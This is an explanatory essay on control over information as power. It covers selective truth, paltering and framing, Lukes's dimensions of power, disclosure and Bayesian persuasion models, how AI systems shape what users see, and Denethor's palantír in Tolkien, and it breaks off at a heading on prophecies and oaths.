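# Control over information as a source of power: selective truth, AI-mediated visibility and who interprets reality for others

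## What control over information means and why it counts as power

Control over information is the ability to decide which facts reach other people, how easily they notice those facts, and whose explanation comes with them. Governments, churches, publishers and advertisers have long had some of this control, and search engines and AI systems now have a good deal of it. It can work without censorship or lies, though people usually associate it with both. Someone can lead an audience to a conclusion that the full evidence would not support by choosing, ordering or framing true statements, a practice called selective truth.

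An American cigarette campaign of the 1940s is a clear example. Reader's Digest had commissioned a laboratory to test seven leading brands, and the laboratory concluded that the differences were small and that no brand deserved a smoker's preference as the less harmful one. The magazine's writer said that, as nails in the smoker's coffin, "one nail is just about as good as another". Old Gold was lowest in nicotine and in tars and resins in the published table, but by a margin too small to matter. Its maker, the P. Lorillard Company, then advertised in newspapers and on the radio that an impartial Reader's Digest test had found Old Gold lowest in both. Other lines in the advertising went further ("Easier on the throat? Sure"), but the sentences about the test reported the table correctly, and the advertisement told readers which page of the magazine to turn to.

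In *P. Lorillard Co. v. Federal Trade Commission*, Lorillard argued that what it had printed in its advertisements was true. Chief Judge Parker (1950) rejected this defence because the advertisements would lead readers to believe the opposite of what the writer of the cited article had meant, and few readers would look the article up. "To tell less than the whole truth is a well known method of deception," he wrote, and the legal test should be the impression an advertisement is likely to leave on the general public.

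### Lying, paltering, omission, framing and agenda setting

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as telling another person something one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. Because the definition depends on the speaker's belief, sincerely repeating a falsehood is not lying, but a true statement can be a lie if the speaker thinks it is false. Some philosophers prefer a wider definition that includes any statement made in order to deceive, even a true one. Under the traditional definition, Lorillard's sentences about the test were not lies.

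*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines paltering as the active use of truthful statements to create a false impression. It gives the example of a recruiter who has interviewed for a marketing job and found only one suitable candidate, Claire, but wants her to think she has rivals. Telling her that three other people could have the job would be a lie. Telling her that more than 100 people applied and that the recruiter interviewed the ten strongest is a palter, because both statements are true but will lead her to the wrong conclusion. If Claire remarks that there must be plenty of other good candidates and the recruiter keeps quiet, that is omission. Omission works only if the target already holds the mistaken belief or fails to ask the right question, whereas a palter creates the belief.

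The same recruiter could also use framing, which means presenting the same facts so that one interpretation comes more easily than another. For example, the recruiter could describe the salary as a fifth more than Claire earns now, when it is also a tenth less than rival firms pay. Another option is agenda setting, which influences what people consider important by covering some matters and leaving out others. The recruiter could talk only about salary, so that Claire goes home weighing the money and never thinks about the hours.

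Framing can have large effects, even when only the wording changes. In *Framing*, a much-used attempt to define the concept, Entman (1993) recounts an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 and to choose between two programmes against it. One would save 200 people for certain. The other offered a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Given this description, 72 percent chose the certain option. When the researchers described the same option as one under which 400 people would die, 22 percent chose it. Entman also cautions that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anyone, because readers bring their own ideas to what they read. This caution applies to all five terms.

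Lying and paltering require an intention to mislead, but omission, framing and agenda-setting do not. An editor short of space leaves things out, any wording frames its subject, and a front page sets an agenda even if no one planned it. Selective truth can therefore arise without a deceiver, which matters a good deal when a machine does the selecting.

### Why it counts as power

In the 1950s and 1960s, American political scientists argued over who really ran their cities. In *Power*, first published in 1974 and later enlarged, Lukes (2005) sorted their positions into three views, or "dimensions", of power, each broader than the one before.

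The one-dimensional view of power focuses on who wins decisions. Robert Dahl, its leading exponent, studied contested issues in New Haven, such as urban renewal and party nominations, and counted whose proposals succeeded and whose failed. Information helps people win such decisions, as money or votes would. For example, a city official who alone has the cost estimates for a new road argues from a stronger position than the residents who oppose it.

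Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that this method misses every dispute that never reaches a vote. In their two-dimensional view, people also exercise power when they keep a matter off the agenda, so that no one has to refuse a demand for change. Entman describes something similar in the American debate before the Gulf War. Politicians argued over whether to attack Iraq at once or try sanctions first, and tacitly agreed not to raise negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. By the usual standards of journalism, a view was not news if no prominent politician was pressing it. Without publicity, the idea of negotiating won few supporters, so politicians were under no pressure to take it up.

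Lukes thought Bachrach and Baratz's view of power was still too narrow, because they looked for people with a grievance whom someone had shut out. His three-dimensional view adds the case in which no grievance forms. One person can have power over others by getting them "to have the desires you want them to have", and Lukes lists the control of information and the mass media among the ordinary ways of doing this. He points out that Dahl's own book contains the remark that leaders "also shape preferences", but Dahl's method had no way to count it.

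If people seem content and a scholar says their contentment goes against their "real interests", it is hard to see what evidence could prove the scholar wrong. Nelson Polsby, an ally of Dahl, raised this serious objection. Lukes answers that evidence can refute the hypotheses behind claims about real interests, and that treating every absence of complaint as genuine agreement rules out manipulation by definition. Still, apparent contentment alone is poor evidence that somebody has shaped people's minds. Lukes reproduces a list by the sociologist Charles Tilly, on which people also submit because they get something in return, because they would lose too much by resisting, or because they are in fact resisting where nobody sees it.

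Selective truth allows a somewhat firmer test than the general theory does, because one can ask what people would conclude if they also had the missing facts. A smoker who chose Old Gold for health reasons would have lost that reason after reading the whole article. The test is not neutral, since someone has to say which facts were missing, but the argument is then about particular facts. Lukes also reserves the word "power" for effects that go against the interests of the person affected, so a teacher who picks a good textbook influences a class without exercising power over it.

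### The pictures people act on

The American journalist Lippmann (1922) explained why information influences behaviour so strongly in *The World Outside and the Pictures in Our Heads*, the opening chapter of *Public Opinion*. People cannot observe most of what they have to act on, so they act on a picture of it, which Lippmann called a pseudo-environment. He wrote that the individual citizen acts on "pictures made by himself or given to him".

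One of Lippmann's examples comes from the United States Senate. On 29 September 1919, senators read in the Washington Post that American marines had landed on the Adriatic coast under British orders, without the US Navy Department's knowledge. One senator demanded to know whether the report was true. Within minutes, another asked what would have happened if marines had died, and the first, forgetting his own question, answered that it would have meant war. Opponents of the League of Nations took the story as proof of their fears, while the Democratic leader defended the landing as legal. Both sides were by then assuming the report was true, even as they debated whether to investigate it. An official account a few days later showed that the marines had landed at the Italian government's request and had fought nobody. Lippmann thought that the man behind the story had probably meant to deceive,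 and that he cared far more about defeating the League than about the Adriatic.

Lippmann also saw a limit to this. People respond to their picture of the world, but their acts take effect in the real one, where relying on a false picture tends to cause trouble sooner or later. The political scientist Adam Przeworski, whom Lukes quotes, goes further and denies that delusions can last on a mass scale. That seems right for a map that sends ships onto rocks, but it is much less convincing for cigarettes. No smoker could have discovered by smoking that Old Gold's advantage was meaningless, so someone else had to correct the advertisement.

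### Access, visibility and interpretation

Readers could look up the table, since the magazine was on sale and Lorillard's advertisement named the page. But the company controlled which line of the table millions of people noticed and what they took it to mean. Control over information can thus be divided into access, visibility and interpretation, and someone may hold one without the others. Access is whether people can get at a fact at all, visibility is whether they are likely to come across it, and interpretation is the authority to say what it means.

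The Soviet government had all of these kinds of control, at least at home, in the days after the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in April 1986. Soviet television announced the accident two days late. The announcement, as given in RFE/RL's *Breaking The News*, was four sentences long. It said that there had been an accident, a reactor was damaged, measures were being taken, the injured were getting help, and a government commission had been set up. It gave no radiation levels. In early May the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the government had still not told its citizens that 49,000 people had left the area, although a senior Kremlin official had given the figure to Western reporters in West Germany. The government was controlling access to information, but only within its own borders. It also controlled visibility, as Soviet newspapers and television covered the countermeasures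 at length, apparently to reassure the public. It shaped interpretation by presenting the accident as already in hand and having its own commission investigate.

The different parts of control over information call for different remedies. Opening an archive restores access, but does little when a fact is already public and nobody sees it. Front-page coverage can make the fact visible, but if readers trust only one expert to explain it, that expert can still shape what they take it to mean.

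### The same parts inside an AI system

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. It learns to do this from training data, an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, that its developer has gathered and filtered. The developer then shapes how the model answers, what it refuses and which tone it takes in a stage called post-training, for instance by rewarding the kinds of answer that human raters prefer. A company that builds a product on the model usually adds a system prompt, which contains instructions that the model receives before the user's message and that the user does not normally see.

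Training data end at some date and have gaps, so many systems also use retrieval, searching the web or another collection for documents to use in the answer. Ranking orders the candidate documents and so determines which ones the system or the user sees first. An AI summary is the machine-written answer that appears above a list of sources or instead of one.

Training data and retrieval mostly affect access to information, ranking affects its visibility, and post-training affects its interpretation, though these pairings are only rough. A system prompt can affect any of the three. In older web search, ranking did most of the selecting, and readers opened the pages and made up their own minds. An AI summary leaves readers less to decide, because the system has already picked the documents, chosen which points to mention and put them into words.

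Someone can control information without saying anything false. In Salon in January 2026, the technology law scholar Adrian Kuenzler gave the example of two people who ask an AI model about a new climate law, one introducing himself as an environmental activist and the other as a business owner. The activist hears that the law may not go far enough, while the business owner hears that it brings compliance costs. Both answers can be accurate. Kuenzler is more concerned that, because a few developers dominate the market, a small but consistent tilt in their models could add up to a large distortion of public debate.

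### Selection and independent judgement

Epistemic autonomy is a person's ability to form and revise beliefs through their own assessment of reasons and evidence. Nobody gathers all their own evidence, so autonomy can't require it. The smoker who wanted less nicotine, read that Old Gold had the least and bought it used their own reasoning, and used it well, but Lorillard, the maker of Old Gold, had chosen the evidence. Lukes saw no way to resolve a related puzzle about honest persuasion, in which one person causes another to change their mind by giving good reasons, yet the other accepts those reasons freely.

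Selection is unavoidable because, as Lippmann insisted, the world is too large and moves too fast for anyone to take in directly. A newspaper that printed everything would be useless. Kuenzler similarly argues that true neutrality in AI is often out of reach, and that attempts to regulate bias away often replace one bias with another. The useful questions are who selects, by what standard, and who can check the result.

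People who agree on the questions can still disagree about how to check this power. Kuenzler puts most hope in competition between developers and in giving users a say in how models work. Guy Rolnik, a professor at the University of Chicago's business school, argues in Stanford GSB's interview series *Power to Truth* that a handful of technology companies now shape what people see and believe without public accountability, and that only laws and legal liability will change this. The Old Gold case gives some support to both views. Reader's Digest, a competing voice, responded first. According to Time, it sent a five-page rebuttal to some 9 million families after the commercials had run for eleven months. The law took much longer. The Federal Trade Commission reopened its case to take evidence on the nicotine claim in June 1945, and Parker's court upheld the resulting order in the last days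 of 1950. Both checks relied on the advertisement being the same for everyone, so that a critic could compare it with the article. An answer that an AI system writes for one user on one occasion is harder to check in that way.

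## How a selection of true statements can mislead

Suppose an official holds ten independent reports on a policy, four favourable and six not. Each report has a 70 percent chance of being favourable if the policy works and a 40 percent chance if it doesn't. The official shows only the four favourable reports, all genuine, to a reader who initially thinks the policy is 50 percent likely to work. The reader's conclusion depends on what they assume about the reports they have not seen.

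This is usually calculated with the likelihood ratio, the probability of seeing a piece of evidence if the policy works divided by the probability of seeing it if the policy doesn't. The ratio is 0.7 / 0.4 = 1.75 for a favourable report and 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5 for an unfavourable one. To revise a belief in light of the evidence, the reader uses Bayes' rule and multiplies their starting odds by the ratio for each independent report. A belief of 50 percent means odds of 1 to 1, so the final odds here are the product of the ratios.

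| Evidence | Probability if the policy works | Probability if it does not | Likelihood ratio | Reader's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four favourable reports | 0.7⁴ = 0.240 | 0.4⁴ = 0.0256 | 9.38 | 90% |
| Six unfavourable reports | 0.3⁶ = 0.00073 | 0.6⁶ = 0.0467 | 0.0156 | 2% |
| All ten reports | 0.000175 | 0.00119 | 0.147 | 13% |

A reader who assumes the four reports are the only ones arrives at odds of 9.38 to 1 that the policy works, or a probability of about 90 percent (9.38 / 10.38). With all ten reports, the odds would be 0.147 to 1, or about 13 percent. The reader has weighed the four reports correctly but is confident in a policy that probably doesn't work.

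Suppose the reader knows that there are ten reports and that the official passes on every favourable one. On seeing four, the reader can infer that the other six were unfavourable. If the policy works, the probability of exactly four favourable reports out of ten is 210 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3⁶, or 3.7 percent. If it doesn't, the probability is 210 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6⁶, or 25.1 percent. The factor of 210 is the number of ways to pick which four reports are favourable. It cancels when the first probability is divided by the second, so the ratio is again 0.147. The reader therefore arrives at a 13 percent probability that the policy works without seeing the missing reports, and the official gains nothing by withholding them.

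### Why silence can reveal the truth

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a general version of this reasoning in 1981. The result is known as unravelling. Suppose equal numbers of goods are worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to a buyer, and each seller can either prove the value of their good or say nothing. If every seller said nothing, the buyer would offer the average, 3. Sellers with a 4 or a 5 therefore do better by proving it. The remaining goods then average 2, so sellers with a 3 prove their value too. That lowers the average to 1.5, so sellers with a 2 do the same. Only sellers with a 1 stay silent, so the buyer knows that a silent seller's good is worth 1.

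*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. He earns more the more he sells. He can report or conceal any item but cannot misreport it, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a demonstration or the law punishes false advertising. He can also be vague, but if he says the product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer might infer that it does not exceed it by much. Milgrom proved that the salesman ends up disclosing everything relevant to the purchase, provided that the buyer responds sensibly to whatever the salesman says and cannot resolve to ignore it.

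The salesman can always show all his data, so he never makes a report that gives the buyer a lower estimate of the product than the full data would. A rational buyer who understands the salesman's habits must also be right on average. Estimates that are never too low can be right on average only if they are never too high, so every report leads the buyer to the same estimate as the full data would.

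For this to work, the audience has to know that the evidence exists, know which way the sender wants to push them, treat silence as bad news, and be able to check what the sender shows them. Disclosure must also be easy and inexpensive for the sender. Milgrom acknowledged how much he had assumed. In his model, the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", which few real audiences can do.

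### How unravelling fails

Silence is much less revealing when the sender might have nothing to report. Ronald Dye showed this in 1985, and Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon developed the point in 1988. *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026) summarises their finding as senders with bad evidence hiding among those who have none. Suppose the official has a 50 percent chance of holding a single report on the policy, and would show it only if it were favourable. A report would be unfavourable with probability 0.3 if the policy works and 0.6 if it doesn't. The reader therefore hears nothing with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65 if the policy works, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80 if it doesn't. Silence lowers the reader's belief that the policy works from 50 to 45 percent. An unfavourable report would have lowered it to 33 percent, so an official who holds one keeps quiet. An official who has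 no report also comes under slight suspicion and can't dispel it.

Doubt about the number of reports has a similar effect. Suppose the reader of the four favourable reports thinks the official is equally likely to have four reports in total or ten, whether or not the policy works. Four good reports out of four would be strong evidence for the policy, and four out of ten would be strong evidence against it. Here the two possibilities almost cancel, so the reader still gives the policy a 50 percent chance of working. The reader is rational and knows that the official would hide bad reports, but is still far from the 13 percent that the full file supports.

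*Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) identifies a common thread in a family of models, which is that the amount of evidence is uncertain and the sender cannot prove that nothing is missing. Its example is a trader who builds up a trading record before showing it to anybody. The audience doesn't know when the record began, so the trader can pretend that it began later and leave out a run of poor early returns.

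A sender can also mislead by choosing when to release true information. *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* considers an audience that cares about the current state of something that changes. If evidence is dated, the sender releases bad news only once it is too old to lower the audience's opinion of the current state. If evidence is undated, the sender sometimes holds back good news that would help immediately, so that it will look recent when released later.

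A sender who expects suspicion may also include some bad news. In *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022), the audience cannot tell how much data the sender saw or whether anything is missing. A near-optimal strategy for the sender is to claim that the state of the world is somewhat better than it is and show data that looks like what the claimed state would produce. The official with ten reports could show the four favourable ones and two of the others. Four out of six is about what a working policy would produce, and a reader who took the six for the whole file would reach 70 percent. That is less than 90, but a reader who would distrust a perfect file may accept one with a few criticisms, so including some unfavourable evidence is weak proof of candour.

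Many people seem not to think enough about what they have not seen. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had some participants in a laboratory game decide whether to disclose information to others, who then acted on what they received. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they had not been told, unless the researchers gave them feedback round after round. Withholding was a sensible response to such trusting receivers. On average, senders predicted receivers' reactions accurately, and those who expected a mild reaction to silence withheld more.

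*Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* reports a related experiment in which senders could disclose two attributes of something instead of only one, as earlier. They revealed more unfavourable information because they thought that showing one attribute and omitting the other would look suspicious. The receivers did not become more suspicious, so the senders had overestimated what receivers would infer from an omission.

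Unravelling also fails when the audience cannot verify the evidence, because the sender's statements are then mere assertions. Often people could check in principle but have no time, like the smokers who could have looked up the Reader's Digest table. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only some of the salesman's data. In one equilibrium, the salesman always reports the most favourable items, as many as the buyer can take in, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst item shown.

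If the reader in the ten-report example has time for only four reports, the official will show the best four. Even an alert reader who allows for this learns only that at least four of the ten were favourable, and cannot tell an official with four good reports from one with nine. The probability of at least four favourable reports is 98.9 percent if the policy works and 61.8 percent if it doesn't, which gives a 62 percent belief that it works. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of situation in the laboratory, with a sender who picks verifiable evidence from a larger pool. The experiment varied the size of the pool and the number of items the sender could show, to separate the effect of selecting evidence from the effect of showing less than the sender could. The theory's main qualitative predictions held up.

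A sender may also withhold information for reasons unrelated to the news itself, such as legal risk or commercial secrecy. An audience that knows this cannot safely read silence as bad news. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) represents all these obstacles as a single cost, or sometimes a benefit, that only the sender knows. In some cases it analyses, uncertainty about this cost leads senders to disclose unfavourable news regularly, so the obstacles do not always favour the sender's side of the story.

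### Designing what people will learn

Besides choosing which known facts to pass on, a sender can decide in advance which facts anyone will learn. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) examines how far this can influence a fully rational audience that knows exactly what the sender is doing.

In their example, a prosecutor and a judge both believe that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The judge considers convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one equally bad, so she convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction every time. He decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run and what to ask the expert witnesses, but the law requires him to report the result in full.

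With no investigation, the judge would acquit everyone. With a perfect investigation, she would convict only the guilty 30 percent. The prosecutor gets the most convictions from an investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Of 100 defendants, it implicates 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent. Since half of those implicated are guilty, the judge is just willing to convict them. (Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she resolves a tie in the prosecutor's favour. If the investigation implicated slightly fewer innocent people, she would have a positive reason to convict.) She acquits the other 40, all of whom are innocent. She therefore convicts 60 percent of defendants, although she knows that 70 percent are innocent.

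It is reasonable for the judge to convict after a guilty result, since acquitting would be no more accurate. But the investigation benefits only the prosecutor, because it leaves the judge's overall accuracy unchanged. Without it, she would acquit everyone and be right about 70 defendants in 100. With it, she is right about the 40 she acquits and 30 of the 60 she convicts, which is also 70.

Bayes' rule allows this because it requires only that the judge's beliefs average out to the 30 percent she started with. The prosecutor leaves her certain of innocence in 40 percent of cases and 50 percent sure of guilt in the other 60 percent (0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3). Making her surer that some defendants are innocent loses him no convictions, since she would have acquitted them anyway. More generally, Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender can gain when there is some information he would want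 to share and a small change of belief would not alter the audience's default decision. The same rule prevents a sender from shifting a rational audience's beliefs on average. It does not protect a reader who thinks the official's favourable reports are the only ones, because each report multiplies the odds by 1.75 and the reader never sees one that lowers them.

Designing an investigation differs from hiding its results. An official who hides six reports still has them, so a sceptical reader can draw conclusions from their absence and a court can order their release. The prosecutor has no hidden results, because he never ran the sharper test that would have cleared the 30 innocent people he convicts. The United States Supreme Court held in *Brady v. Maryland* that prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and Kamenica and Gentzkow use that ruling to justify their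 assumption that the prosecutor reports whatever he finds. They also show that the outcome would be the same if he could conceal the result, so long as the judge knew which investigation he had run and could verify what he showed her. Unravelling would force him to disclose the result, and he would still convict 60 percent of defendants.

Commercial research offers similar opportunities. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention tobacco companies, which commission outside studies of the health effects of smoking. Such a company may find it hard to suppress a study's findings, but it can limit in advance how precise the study will be. Public registers of medical trials, which record a trial's design before it enrols anyone, make results harder to hide, but they cannot by themselves make a sponsor investigate a question whose answer would damage it.

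The theory's weak point is its assumption of commitment. The judge must know how the investigation works and trust the prosecutor to stick to it. If the prosecutor can say whatever he likes, *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) notes, the judge ignores him and acquits everyone. Kamenica and Gentzkow therefore treat their result as an upper limit on what a sender can gain from a rational audience by any kind of communication. Outside their model, a sender can both design experiments and hide them. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026), a sender first runs an experiment that everyone sees, and may then run others that the audience learns of only if the sender reports them.

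### When competing sources restore the truth

An opponent of the policy with access to the same ten reports would, out of self-interest, publish the six that the official left out. Readers would then have all ten and would reach 13 percent, even without being sceptical about missing evidence.

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines when competition between interested parties brings out verifiable information. Competition may be unnecessary if the person deciding is sophisticated and knows what information to expect and what each party wants, since unravelling already brings everything out. If that person is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition is generally not enough, but it can compensate when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) restates the key condition as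 a requirement that some sender wants the truth known, whatever it turns out to be.

Opposed senders who design investigations also tend to reveal the truth. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) shows that when one sender's gain is exactly the others' loss, full revelation is typically the only stable outcome, however many senders there are. In the laboratory experiment in *Competition in Persuasion An Experiment* (2021), adding a second sender increased the total information revealed and raised the receiver's earnings, but the two senders together still did not reveal everything. The first sender also made less use of a noisy signal than a lone sender did.

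Competition can reduce the information people receive, as Gentzkow and Kamenica show with an example of two drug companies. Each company's drug has a 20 percent chance of working well for a given patient, and each company can either let patients find out whether its drug suits them or reveal nothing. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work for them. If neither company reveals anything, each sells to 25 percent of patients. If both reveal, cautious patients also buy when a drug works for them, and each company sells to 34 percent. But a company that reveals alone sells to only 20 percent, because the patients who always buy choose the rival's drug when the first doesn't suit them, and the rival sells to 40 percent. Each company therefore sells more by revealing nothing, whatever the other does, so patients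 learn nothing, although companies acting together would have told them.

The outcome changes if each company can also publish tests of its rival's drug, because both then want to. Gentzkow and Kamenica generalise this into a condition on what senders can reveal. Competition never leaves the audience with less information than collusion would if each sender, acting alone, can bring about any more informative outcome that the group could produce together. If senders can't do this, competition leaves the audience with less information than collusion when the senders have certain interests. Having several sources therefore matters less than whether each can investigate what the others would prefer to leave unexamined.

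Giving both sides equal space can still mislead, because it hides how rare one side's evidence is. Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, imagine two advocates who draw true observations from the same population. One observation in five equals 9 and the rest equal 4, so the true average is 5. If one advocate shows only 9s, the other shows only 4s, and the display contains equal numbers of each, an audience that averages what it sees gets 6.5, even though every number shown is true.

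One remedy is to give each side equal opportunities instead of equal output. The organiser assigns every observation a fixed share of attention in advance, and an advocate who withholds an observation loses its share. The upward advocate has 9s for only a fifth of its slots and leaves the rest empty, while the downward advocate fills four fifths of its slots with 4s. With a large enough pool of observations, the visible record settles at 20 percent 9s and 80 percent 4s, for an average of 5. If advocates can move unused attention to their favourite items, the average returns to 6.5. The rule is demanding because someone has to register the evidence beforehand and stop either side from adding more.

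*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) considers a user who consults several AI models, each with aims somewhat different from the user's own. The models compete to influence what the user does. If some weighted mix of their aims comes close to the user's, competition can serve the user about as well as a single model that shared those aims completely. For example, if one adviser favours cheap products too strongly and another favours durable ones too strongly, a mix of the two may match what a buyer wants. But if both have a stake in the same manufacturer, no mix removes that bias. The condition is easier to meet with more varied models, but not with a larger number of similar ones.

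### Shared owners, shared inputs and private messages

An owner who controls both sides can undo much of the benefit of competition. If the official's backers also own the opposition newspaper, neither outlet has reason to print the six unfavourable reports. In the drug example, if each company can test both drugs, a joint venture that coordinates the trials can only reduce what patients know. Gentzkow and Kamenica point out that separate owners may also withhold information when they speak in turn. One may keep quiet about something it would like known, for fear that speaking will prompt others to reveal something worse. Their model also assumes that no sender can drown out the others with useless messages, which is a generous assumption because readers have limited time.

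Independent outlets also fail to correct one another if they rely on the same input. Suppose two newspapers each receive the four favourable reports from the official and write them up in different words. A reader who mistakes these for eight independent reports multiplies the odds by 1.75 eight times, reaching 88 to 1, or 99 percent certainty, so the second newspaper has made the error worse. Gentzkow and Kamenica make the same distinction in their definitions, where two independent tests of equal quality carry more information than one, but two perfectly correlated tests carry no more than either alone.

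Private messages remove another safeguard, since an opponent can answer a claim only if someone who knows better sees it. *Persuading Voters* (2019) distinguishes public signals, which every voter receives, from private ones, which reach each voter through a separate channel. An AI system that writes a different answer for each user has private channels of this kind. *Persuading Voters in District-based Elections* (2020) proves that in some elections the best private messages guarantee a candidate's victory, while no public message gives the candidate any chance of winning.

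This can happen even if every message is true. In a simple example, a candidate has one of three plans, A, B or C, and needs votes from two of the three voters. The voters think the plans are equally likely and know how the campaign chooses its messages. Each votes for the candidate only if they expect to gain.

| Voter | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | +10 | −9 | −20 |
| Ben | −20 | +10 | −9 |
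| Carla | −9 | −20 | +10 |

With no further information, all three expect to lose and vote against. No public announcement can win over two of them. Anna votes in favour only if the announcement leaves A at least nine tenths as likely as B, and Ben only if it leaves B at least twice as likely as A. These conditions cannot both hold, and the other two pairs conflict in the same way.

The campaign can privately tell each voter that the plan is not the one they fear most, whenever that is true. If Anna hears that the plan is not C, she knows it is A or B and expects to gain half a point on average. Whichever plan the candidate has, two of the three voters receive such a message, so the candidate always wins. Suppose the plan is A. Anna hears that it is not C, and Carla hears that it is not B. If they compare messages, both learn that it is A, Carla changes her vote, and the candidate loses.

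## Selective knowledge in fiction

Writers of fiction described deception by selective truth long before economists modelled it. A novel or play can show in detail what the deceiver left out, what the victim already believed and why nobody corrected the victim. It isn't evidence of how often such deceptions succeed or how strong their effect is, because the author decides whether the victim falls for them.

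### Denethor and the seeing-stone

In J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings* (1954–55), a palantír is a crystal sphere that shows its user distant places and lets them communicate with anyone looking into another palantír. It cannot show anything false. Denethor, who governs Minas Tirith, has one. Sauron, whose armies are attacking the city, has another and is powerful enough to influence what Denethor sees. After Denethor's death, the wizard Gandalf explains, in a passage reprinted in LitCharts' *The Seeing Stones Symbol Analysis*, that Denethor "saw nonetheless only those things which that Power permitted him to see". Gandalf adds that what Denethor learned was often useful to him.

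The stone's accuracy helped to deceive Denethor. He would soon have stopped trusting it if it had shown him false troop movements. Instead, he came to think he knew more than anyone around him. When Gandalf urged him to keep fighting, he replied that he had seen more than Gandalf knew and that Gandalf's hope was only ignorance. Gandalf was a second source of information, but Denethor dismissed him as badly informed and suspected him of wanting to rule in Denethor's place.

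Denethor also mentions a fleet with black sails coming up the river, which he takes for the enemy's. The ships are real, but Aragorn, the heir to the throne, has captured them and is bringing reinforcements. Denethor kills himself before they arrive. SQPN's *The Sin of Denethor*, the notes to a podcast episode, treats the fleet as one of the true images Sauron chose to make Denethor despair. Tolkien leaves this less certain, since neither Denethor nor Gandalf says that Sauron knew who was aboard, and Sauron's soldiers are bewildered when their enemies come off the ships. The defenders on the city walls, who see the black sails directly, make the same mistake as Denethor, but they live to see Aragorn's banner. Sauron's clearest contribution to Denethor's mistake was the earlier images of Sauron's strength, which left Denethor ready to see any ship as hostile.

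Denethor was also right about the enemy's strength. Gandalf later tells the surviving commanders that the stones show nothing false and that their armies cannot win by force. Their remaining hope is that the hobbit Frodo will destroy the Ring on which Sauron's power depends, a plan Sauron does not suspect. Denethor knew of this plan but thought it mad. Nothing he saw of Sauron's armies could have made it look more promising, and after so many images of them he gave it almost no weight.

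Sauron has power over the stones, but the true images he sees in them mislead him as well. When another hobbit, Pippin, looks into a stone, Sauron takes him for the one carrying the Ring. Aragorn later shows himself to Sauron on purpose, and Sauron, alarmed, attacks too early.

Tolkien gives Denethor few chances to discover his mistake. *Palantíri*, an entry in the fan-written encyclopedia Tolkien Gateway, says Gondor's leaders had stopped using the city's stone for fear that Sauron held another. It adds that the Stewards who ruled after them kept the stone's existence secret. Denethor broke with this practice and used the stone alone, so nobody could suggest another meaning for what he saw. *Seeing Stones in Dark Towers* (Cook, 2024) compares the stones to Wormtongue, a king's counsellor in the same story who secretly serves an enemy. The literary scholar Tom Shippey draws a different lesson,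 that people should do their duty without trying to foresee how things will end. On his reading, more information might not have helped Denethor.

### How critics of technology firms use the stone

Palantir Technologies, founded in 2003 to supply data analysis to intelligence agencies, took its name from Tolkien's seeing stones. Co-founder Joe Lonsdale has said the name refers to a cautionary tale about the stones' power falling into the wrong hands. Kaiho (2026), in *誰がパランティアを監視するのか？* ("Who Watches Palantir?"), argues in response that the people the stones ruined were very nearly the right people to hold them. The wizard Saruman led the order sent to oppose Sauron and understood the danger as well as anyone. Denethor had lawful authority over his stone and used it to defend his people. Kaiho's reading fits the novel better than Lonsdale's, since Denethor never joins Sauron and is still ruined.

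In *Palantir ve güç istemi* ("Palantir and the will to power"), Zabcı criticises a 22-point manifesto that Palantir posted in April 2026. She argues that people who look into Tolkien's seeing stone risk being steered by what they see, and that Palantir likewise gives its customers a framework for interpreting data as well as the data itself. Those customers could therefore be steered too. *Любимият изкуствен интелект на Тръмп убива* ("Trump's favourite AI kills"), in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, mentions that Sauron showed people partial truths, but its main complaint about Palantir is mass surveillance. Sauron uses the stones both to watch people and to influence what they see, but a company may do only one of these, so evidence that it watches people does not show that it also presents them with selective truths.

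Others apply the story to social media. Liptak, in *Middle-earth disinfo campaigns*, compares the palantír to phones and news feeds, and a speaker on the SQPN podcast likens Sauron to an algorithm serving an endless scroll of doom. Like Denethor, someone scrolling a feed can despair at pictures that are all true but unrepresentative. But Sauron wanted Denethor's city to fall, whereas a feed may favour alarming posts simply because people keep watching them. Liptak also calls Sauron's method a disinformation campaign, a term he associates with counterfactual information. Denethor's images were accurate, so learning to spot fakes would not have protected him.

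### Prophecies and oaths

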